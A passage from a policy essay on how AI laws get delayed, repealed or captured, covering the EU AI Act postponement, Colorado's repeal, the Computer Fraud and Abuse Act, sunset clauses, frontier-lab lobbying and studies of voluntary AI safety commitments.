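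The EU took about eight months to postpone an AI Act deadline that hardly anyone thought workable. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, and job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. The postponement didn't change the Act's system of risk levels, so we can't infer from it whether the EU could replace a framework already in effect.

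### Colorado's repeal

Colorado did replace its framework, the 2024 AI Act, which covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The act was not a frontier law, but its replacement is the best American example of a legislature changing its mind about AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the 2024 act. Its duties were to begin in February 2026.

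EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that attempts to amend the Act failed in the 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, where legislators considered several bills on the Act but changed only its start date, Government Technology reported. The new date was 30 June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to LawFuel, the federal government had never before tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a judge froze enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

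The original Act required companies to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programs and assess the effects of their systems. The new Act drops these requirements. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. The new Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

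People disagree about whether the repeal corrected an error. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. The original duties never applied to anyone, so nobody knows how much discrimination they would have prevented or what they would have cost. Legislators were responding to predictions, industry pressure and a lawsuit, so although the repeal shows that they could change the law, it does not show that they had learned it was wrong.

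Replacing the Colorado AI Act still took two years, even though the governor had wanted changes from the start. Businesses had been preparing for the original act throughout, and Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) told them that "you were preparing for the wrong thing." Neither law protected Coloradans during those two years.

The usual causes of lock-in were weak in Colorado. Many companies cared more about reducing compliance work than about protecting what they had already spent, and no agency had built its work around enforcing the Act. Other states had not widely copied the framework either, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. A law is probably easiest to replace before it takes effect, which is when both Colorado and the EU made their changes.

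### Thirty-five years of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how hard it can be to correct a law once people depend on it. Congress passed a narrow computer crime law in 1984, after a House committee report had cited *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who nearly starts a nuclear war from a home computer. The 1986 act expanded that law, mainly to protect computers used by the government and banks. It punished people who used a computer without authorization or exceeded their authorization.

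Congress never defined "without authorization," and the phrase came to cover far more than anyone pictured in 1986. In 1994, Congress let companies sue under the act, and they used it against departing employees and against competitors who copied data from their websites. A 1996 amendment extended the act to computers used in interstate commerce, which soon meant nearly every computer on the internet.

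Some prosecutors and courts concluded that breaking a website's terms of use, or an employer's computer policy, could be a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors charged Lori Drew in 2008 over a fake MySpace profile, though a judge later threw out the conviction. In 2011 they charged the activist Aaron Swartz, who had downloaded millions of academic articles from a university network. Swartz died in 2013 while awaiting trial. Members of Congress introduced bills to narrow the act in 2013 and 2015, but neither passed.

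The Supreme Court finally narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled six to three that misusing information that a person is allowed to access is not a crime under the act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the government's interpretation would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity." The Court left open whether a written policy, without a technical barrier, can make part of a computer off limits. A year later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

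The framework has lasted fairly well, because a ban on breaking into other people's computers still makes sense. The fault was in a definition, which a court only partly corrected after 35 years. This suggests that even details can be hard to fix. Gridlock doesn't explain the delay, since Congress amended the act several times, usually to make it broader. Prosecutors and companies benefited from a broad law and asked Congress to expand it, while the people at risk from it were scattered and mostly unaware of the danger.

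Colorado and the EU are more encouraging, but we can't use these three histories to estimate the probability of replacement in the two-period example. They suggest that this probability falls sharply once a law is in force and a powerful group benefits from it.

### Broad standards and adjustable thresholds

A legislature that expects its rules to go out of date can write broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care. The broad language of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did not become obsolete, but it let prosecutors and plaintiffs stretch the law in directions Congress had not considered. This danger is smaller for a civil duty than for a criminal one, because a civil duty does not expose anyone to prison while the courts settle its meaning. A broad duty also leaves open whom it applies to, which is why SB 1047 needed a compute threshold in addition to its duty of reasonable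 care.

Legislators can instead let an agency change the compute threshold, as SB 1047 would have done. The bill's original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one, according to the text in AGORA. But the bill would have covered a new model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not lower that amount. Once training became cheap enough to produce a dangerous model for $90 million, the law would not have covered that model, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

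In Europe, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, but CSIS's 2026 comparison still listed the original number. An agency may have little reason to act when any change will annoy somebody, and it can also use the power to loosen a rule while the public isn't paying attention. Giving an agency this power carries a further legal risk in the United States. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to say plainly what the agency may change.

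The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Colorado's new law lets the attorney general refine the meaning of "materially influence," the phrase that determines which uses of software the law covers. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also means an election for attorney general could change the law's scope.

### Duties to review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to make annual recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department has been collecting suggestions through a public form, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before the deadline, early enough for officials to consider it.

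If the legislature acted on the first report and passed a new definition in the autumn of 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber passed it as an urgency measure. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would by then take fewer than 2 × 10^24. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports a narrow law, but it too says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier."

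The state has been willing to reconsider the rest of the law. In November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom released recommendations for replacing much of its approach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state rather than companies set baseline safety standards, that outsiders test models throughout training and use, and that officials be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It also proposes letting the state limit AI systems that design their own successors.

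Passing SB 53 first does not seem to have made these changes to the framework harder to propose. It may have helped, since the state now has officials who work on the problem. But Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to these proposals. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), expects the state's early choices about coverage, safety frameworks and incident reports to shape its management of AI risks "for years to come." It supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. The Hugging Face case shows how a badly chosen definition can prevent the state from getting that evidence.

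### Sunset clauses and experiments

A review can end with nothing happening, which leaves the law in place. With a sunset clause, doing nothing ends it.

A law with a sunset clause is not obviously better than an ordinary one. In the second period of the two-period example, a law already in force is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. If the legislature reviews the law and acts on what it has learned, it keeps a good law and drops a bad one, for an average of 5. If it does nothing, an ordinary law stays in force and is worth 2 on average, while a law with a sunset clause expires and is worth nothing. If the chance of a proper review is *a* without the clause and *b* with it, the ordinary law is worth 2 + 3*a* on average and the law with the clause is worth 5*b*. When *a* is 20%, the clause helps only if *b* is above 52%.

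The answer changes if the law gets worse with age. Suppose an outdated threshold cuts the value of the good law from 10 to 5. Without a review, keeping the law is then worth −0.5 on average, so the sunset clause is better even if it doesn't make a review more likely. Sunset clauses therefore suit the parts of a law that go out of date fastest. A legislature could let a compute threshold expire after two years and require an agency to set the next one, while keeping the duty to report incidents in force.

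Sunset clauses have had mixed results. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A majority of senators voted to renew the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons, but the bill carrying the renewal failed, and the ban expired after ten years. Utah did better, though its legislature can act far more easily than Congress can. The state's 2024 AI law, which covered disclosure to consumers, was due to expire in May 2025, and that spring the legislature extended it to 2027 and narrowed some of its requirements.

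Which provisions expire also matters. Colorado's new law gives companies 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can sue, but that right ends in 2030, so the law becomes stricter if legislators do nothing. The House's June 2026 draft limited its preemption of state laws to three years, so inaction would have given the states their powers back. In both cases, those who want to keep the expiring provision have to win a vote to extend it.

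Legislators can also pass an experimental law, which applies to some people or places for a limited time so that officials can compare the results. Differences between American state laws create something similar. Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier models and California does not, but comparing the two states would reveal little about whether evaluation prevents incidents, because a developer usually sells the same model in both. If Illinois's evaluators find a flaw and the developer fixes it, Californians benefit too.

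Within a year or two of trying out a rule, a legislature could learn how much the rule burdens companies, which can report how long an evaluation took, what they paid for it and whether it delayed a release. That is too short a time to learn whether the rule prevents a rare catastrophe.

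## Whether early statutes protect the largest companies

Many opponents of early legislation expect a frontier AI statute to protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from smaller competitors, because a rule that costs two companies the same amount can hurt the smaller one far more. If they are right, the loss of competitors that never form counts toward *F*, the harm and cost under the faster law.

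Early statutes could protect the largest companies in two ways. Those companies could shape a rule to suit themselves, which is regulatory capture, or legislators could write a rule in good faith that only large companies can afford to follow. Exempting small companies deals with the problem of affordability but may do nothing about capture.

### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can obtain from politicians in return for votes and money, and argued that established firms often use it to keep others out. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroad journeys were so long that trucks posed little threat to the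 railroads.

Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies and costs 100 million customers $5 each. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer will write to Congress over $5. Dickinson applies this reasoning to technology and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a company can get a rule it wants without having captured anyone, since it may want what the public needs. Capture can also produce a weak law or no law at all. If the leading companies do best without rules, they may have lobbied for a long delay.

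### Fixed costs and size exemptions

Suppose a statute requires every developer to spend $2 million a year on testing and paperwork. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first without and then with an exemption for companies earning $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $200 million | 1% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
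| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company's burden is 500 times the largest company's. The exemption removes the most extreme disparities. A company that grows past $500 million has to start paying, but $2 million is too little to discourage it from growing.

The $500 million revenue threshold comes from the California and New York laws. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a giant company is not exempt. A smaller developer that crosses the compute threshold must still tell the state about serious incidents and publish a report when it releases a model, but it does not need a safety framework. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites both laws as examples of how to shield smaller companies, and that startups dispute this.

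Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI start-up can afford. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could easily pay for a safety framework, but California would not require one. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier also counts spending. For a company just above its limits of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, a $2 million duty would cost 4% of revenue but only about 0.6% of yearly AI spending. The share of spending is the better guide to the burden because investors fund most of that spending.

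A reporting law is unlikely to keep a new company out of frontier AI, because building the models costs hundreds of times more than complying with it. A law that required government approval before each release could be a much bigger obstacle, because a large company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a new one may have nothing else to sell.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers the best evidence on how a digital statute affects competition. It covers nearly every organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU and has few exemptions for small ones. Large American technology companies lobbied against it, so if it helped them, that is more likely because of its cost to others than because they shaped it to their advantage.

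Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect. They reported in a 2018 working paper that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American deals, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. These are large effects, but the paper covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American venture investment was also booming that year, which could explain part of the gap.

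In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. That estimate assumes that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. It also leaves out any gains in privacy. Other changes in the store at the time could account for some of the decline. They are difficult to rule out because most developers offered their apps in Europe, which makes it hard to find apps unaffected by the GDPR for comparison.

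Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured concentration more directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard index of concentration rose by 17%. The index would rise that much in a three-vendor market if shares went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, though it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

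Together these studies are good evidence that a broad digital law can hurt small companies, at least for a while. They are most relevant to AI laws that cover many ordinary businesses, such as Colorado's original act or the EU's duties for high-risk uses. They are much less relevant to California's SB 53, because the GDPR covered hundreds of thousands of small firms, while SB 53 imposes its main duties on a handful of very large ones.

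One effect of the GDPR could still carry over to AI laws. Website owners may have kept the big vendors because the GDPR made owners partly responsible for what their vendors did with people's data, and a well-known vendor felt safer. Similarly, a bank choosing an AI model may prefer one that an outside evaluator has checked. The exemption could then hurt small developers, which would have no evaluation to show. A law could reduce this harm by letting exempt companies opt in.

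### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying by the frontier companies grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the industry's spending jumped that quarter as stricter regulation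 became more likely.

These totals show that the companies care about federal policy, but they do not show what the companies asked for. Disclosure forms list the bills and issues a company lobbied on but omit its position and how much it spent on each.

AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, split into two networks. Leading the Future, which generally opposes strict regulation, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI's investors. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which favors safety rules.

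The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of election records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

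Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs do not seem to have gained much from their spending in November. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put their combined spending at $250 million and found that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs also lost.

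If RAISE protected the largest companies, OpenAI's backers should have welcomed it, but they paid to defeat its sponsor. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture argument, although some of those backers also invest in smaller AI companies, so their interests are mixed. Anthropic's donations fit the argument better, since it paid to elect people who favor regulation. James Lewis, a former diplomat, gave Earle the cynical explanation: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

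### Evidence in public comments

Companies can also influence officials by knowing more than the officials do. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one form of this "information capture," in which well-funded groups gain an advantage by overwhelming an agency with technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in public comments about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 US federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing attachments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

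Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of commenter except individuals. For comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.15 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of the commenters in that part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them, or 5%, accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture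 regulators this way.

That conclusion is reasonable for comments, but counting citations can miss a frontier developer's advantage. Its most valuable information is what happened inside its own laboratory, which it can tell an agency about without citing anything. The business category also covers far more than frontier developers, and nobody knows which comments changed an official's mind. Across 854 federal rules from an earlier study that the paper describes, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

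Tran and colleagues also suggest that companies may call for "evidence-based" policy to delay regulation, since the same companies offer so little evidence. Their data cannot show a motive, but the mismatch gives legislators good reason to ask a company that wants to wait for more evidence what it has already collected.

### What the companies have proposed

In June 2026 a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published a blueprint for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's plan for "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and then preempt the states. This would require little change from a company that already follows those laws, and would protect it from stricter state laws.

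Anthropic (2026) asked for further requirements the same month, including mandatory outside evaluation. Amodei wanted preemption to be "surgical," leaving the states free to regulate other subjects such as child safety.

The bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress, which Politico published in draft in October, was weaker than many of its supporters expected. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department but not need a license, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators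 would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Both criticisms could be right. A bill that requires little of the largest companies and applies to many small ones is roughly what Stigler's theory would predict.

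On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei says that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits (passages quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

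Sacks also called this plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of its requirements, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the requirements would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own interests here.

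His point about custom models is a good one if a law imposes costs per model. At $2 million each, a company that adapts 50 models for different customers would pay $100 million, 50 times as much as a company with one model. But these costs arise only if a light modification of someone else's model counts as a new frontier model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines mostly avoid this problem, because a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

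Sacks also objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the 10^27 he associates with leading models, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That comparison looks weaker now that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed, as described in the previous section, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, or ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks is still right that a start-up could cross the threshold. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips that cost $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their top speed. A revenue or spending condition like those in the California law and the FRONTIER Act would exempt most such companies, whatever compute threshold Congress chose.

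### Self-interest and sincere concern

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. Sacks replied that the companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to the headline of Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and the technology may advance almost as fast without it. Someone who sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down would therefore still want a law, so a company that calls for one without slowing down on its own isn't necessarily insincere. But a company that does give something up alone provides better evidence of sincerity than one that only asks for rules.

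Anthropic has given up a little. It has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The price alone doesn't show whether investors expected regulation to protect the company or thought it was managing its risks well.

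The terms a company asks for are better evidence of its motives. A company seeking protection would want rules that mainly burden smaller rivals, immunity from lawsuits and a federal law that blocks stricter state ones, while a company worried about its own technology would accept rules that burden it more than others. Amodei's November plan does fairly well on this test. It would still allow lawsuits and most state laws, and its waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies if Congress limited it to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does.

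The October draft does worse, and it deserves more weight than the essay because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers and didn't expect the public to see it. Amodei may have changed his mind in six weeks or responded to the backlash. The bill Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be more informative than either document, particularly if Congress offers them a weaker bill with broad preemption.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. He may have changed his mind each time because of the danger, but his positions have also suited OpenAI's commercial needs.

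Legislators can judge a bill without settling its supporters' motives. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor illegally when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' support did not make the Baptists insincere or show whether the bans did more good than harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. If the worry is regulatory capture, keeping those companies from designing the rules is a more direct remedy than delaying legislation.

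### Incumbents without a statute

The case for delay also depends on the market staying more open without a statute. A few companies came to lead frontier AI in the United States before any American frontier law took effect. Their advantages were expensive chips, data centers, scarce researchers and large numbers of customers. These advantages remain while Congress waits, and most of them grow.

The leading companies also set the standards that later laws adopt. They wrote their own safety frameworks before California required any, and legislators then borrowed the practice. A new competitor may therefore have to follow rules that its rivals designed around how they already work, even if no lobbyist asked for them. An earlier statute could have left more of the standard-setting to public officials, though in 2023 those officials would have needed a lot of help from the same few companies.

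Delay also gives those companies time to build up more money to spend on shaping the eventual law. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it had spent a year earlier. A small reporting law passed in 2023 would have faced a much smaller lobby than the bills now before Congress. However, public concern about AI has also grown, and the midterm results suggest that the side that spends more does not always win.

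Capture can happen without legislation. On 29 September 2026, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. A legislature normally has to publish a bill and vote on it, which gives smaller companies and the public a chance to object. The president and a few chief executives can make such an agreement without either step.

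## Voluntary commitments and standards as a substitute

The White House accord of September 2026 is soft law, meaning commitments, codes and standards that guide conduct but that no state can directly enforce. If soft law protects the public while a legislature deliberates, then *D*, the harm done during the wait, is smaller and delay is easier to defend.

Gary Marchant, one of the scholars behind the 2011 book on the pacing problem, argued for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He said it is more flexible than a statute, lets people try a rule and drop it if it fails, and can apply across national borders. He also thought it irresponsible to wait for legislatures. Fifteen years earlier, he had heard people insist that only a statute could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no statute specific to it.

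Marchant is right that companies can revise voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can amend laws. Anthropic put four versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. California would normally need until January 2028 to change one definition in SB 53.

But companies also have to keep their promises. They need a reason to comply, outsiders need a way to check whether they have, and there must be consequences for breaking a promise. Marchant's best example comes from stem cell research, where the top journals publish work only from scientists who show that they followed agreed standards. Scientists badly want to publish, so they have a strong reason to comply.

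A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*c* < *p* × *s*,

where *c* is the cost of keeping it, *p* is the chance that outsiders discover a breach and *s* is what the company loses if they do. Suppose a promise to test a model thoroughly delays its release and costs $50 million. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing that the company skipped the tests, being caught has to cost it more than $250 million.

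Marchant admitted that AI is a hard case. Outsiders struggle to see inside the systems, and some guidelines ask companies to give up profits.

### Who can change the promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it exempted GPT-4.

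At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies eventually signed. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the large developers' industry association, explains how a framework is supposed to work. The company names an ability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. It then compares each new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly more capable, the company can test it for a skill that experts think amateurs lack, such as laboratory work. It can also have volunteers simulate much of an attack, some with the model's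 help and some without. A model found to have the named ability needs stronger safeguards before release.

The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary in a narrower sense, because developers can choose whether to sign it but must still obey the AI Act. Signing gives them a way to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most powerful models. Meta refused to sign, so it must show this by other means.

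In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the first two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. A new government can therefore alter soft law as easily as a company that changes its mind.

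The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 executive order that followed the Mythos disclosure, added a second testing program. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," which can be well before the public gets it. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

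The order gave officials 60 days to design the program, and they finished almost exactly on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Few legislatures could match that speed, but the White House did not publish the result, so outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has followed it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the September accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

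| Instrument | Who can change it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies and the White House | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The companies and the host governments | Bad publicity |
| Company safety frameworks | The company alone | Bad publicity, plus possible fines in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, with companies and outside experts | No penalty under the code, but fines for breaking the Act |
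| CAISI testing agreements | The company and CAISI | No public penalty |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The president | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies and the White House | Bad publicity |

Bad publicity sometimes has little effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

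### What compliance studies found

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had anticipated this problem. By 2021 they had collected 634 soft law programs on AI from around the world and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. The more effective programs had a credible indirect way to enforce their terms, and people regarded them as legitimate.

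The 2023 White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism either, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the monitoring themselves. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point when its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

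The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements.

The 53% figure is an unreliable measure of how many promises were kept. A company may guard its weights carefully but say little about how, for good security reasons, and some of the eleven that scored zero hardly develop models at all. Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies advertise anyway. The study cannot measure how much the commitments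 changed any company's behavior. It does show that at the end of 2024, about 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies had promised by scoring the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

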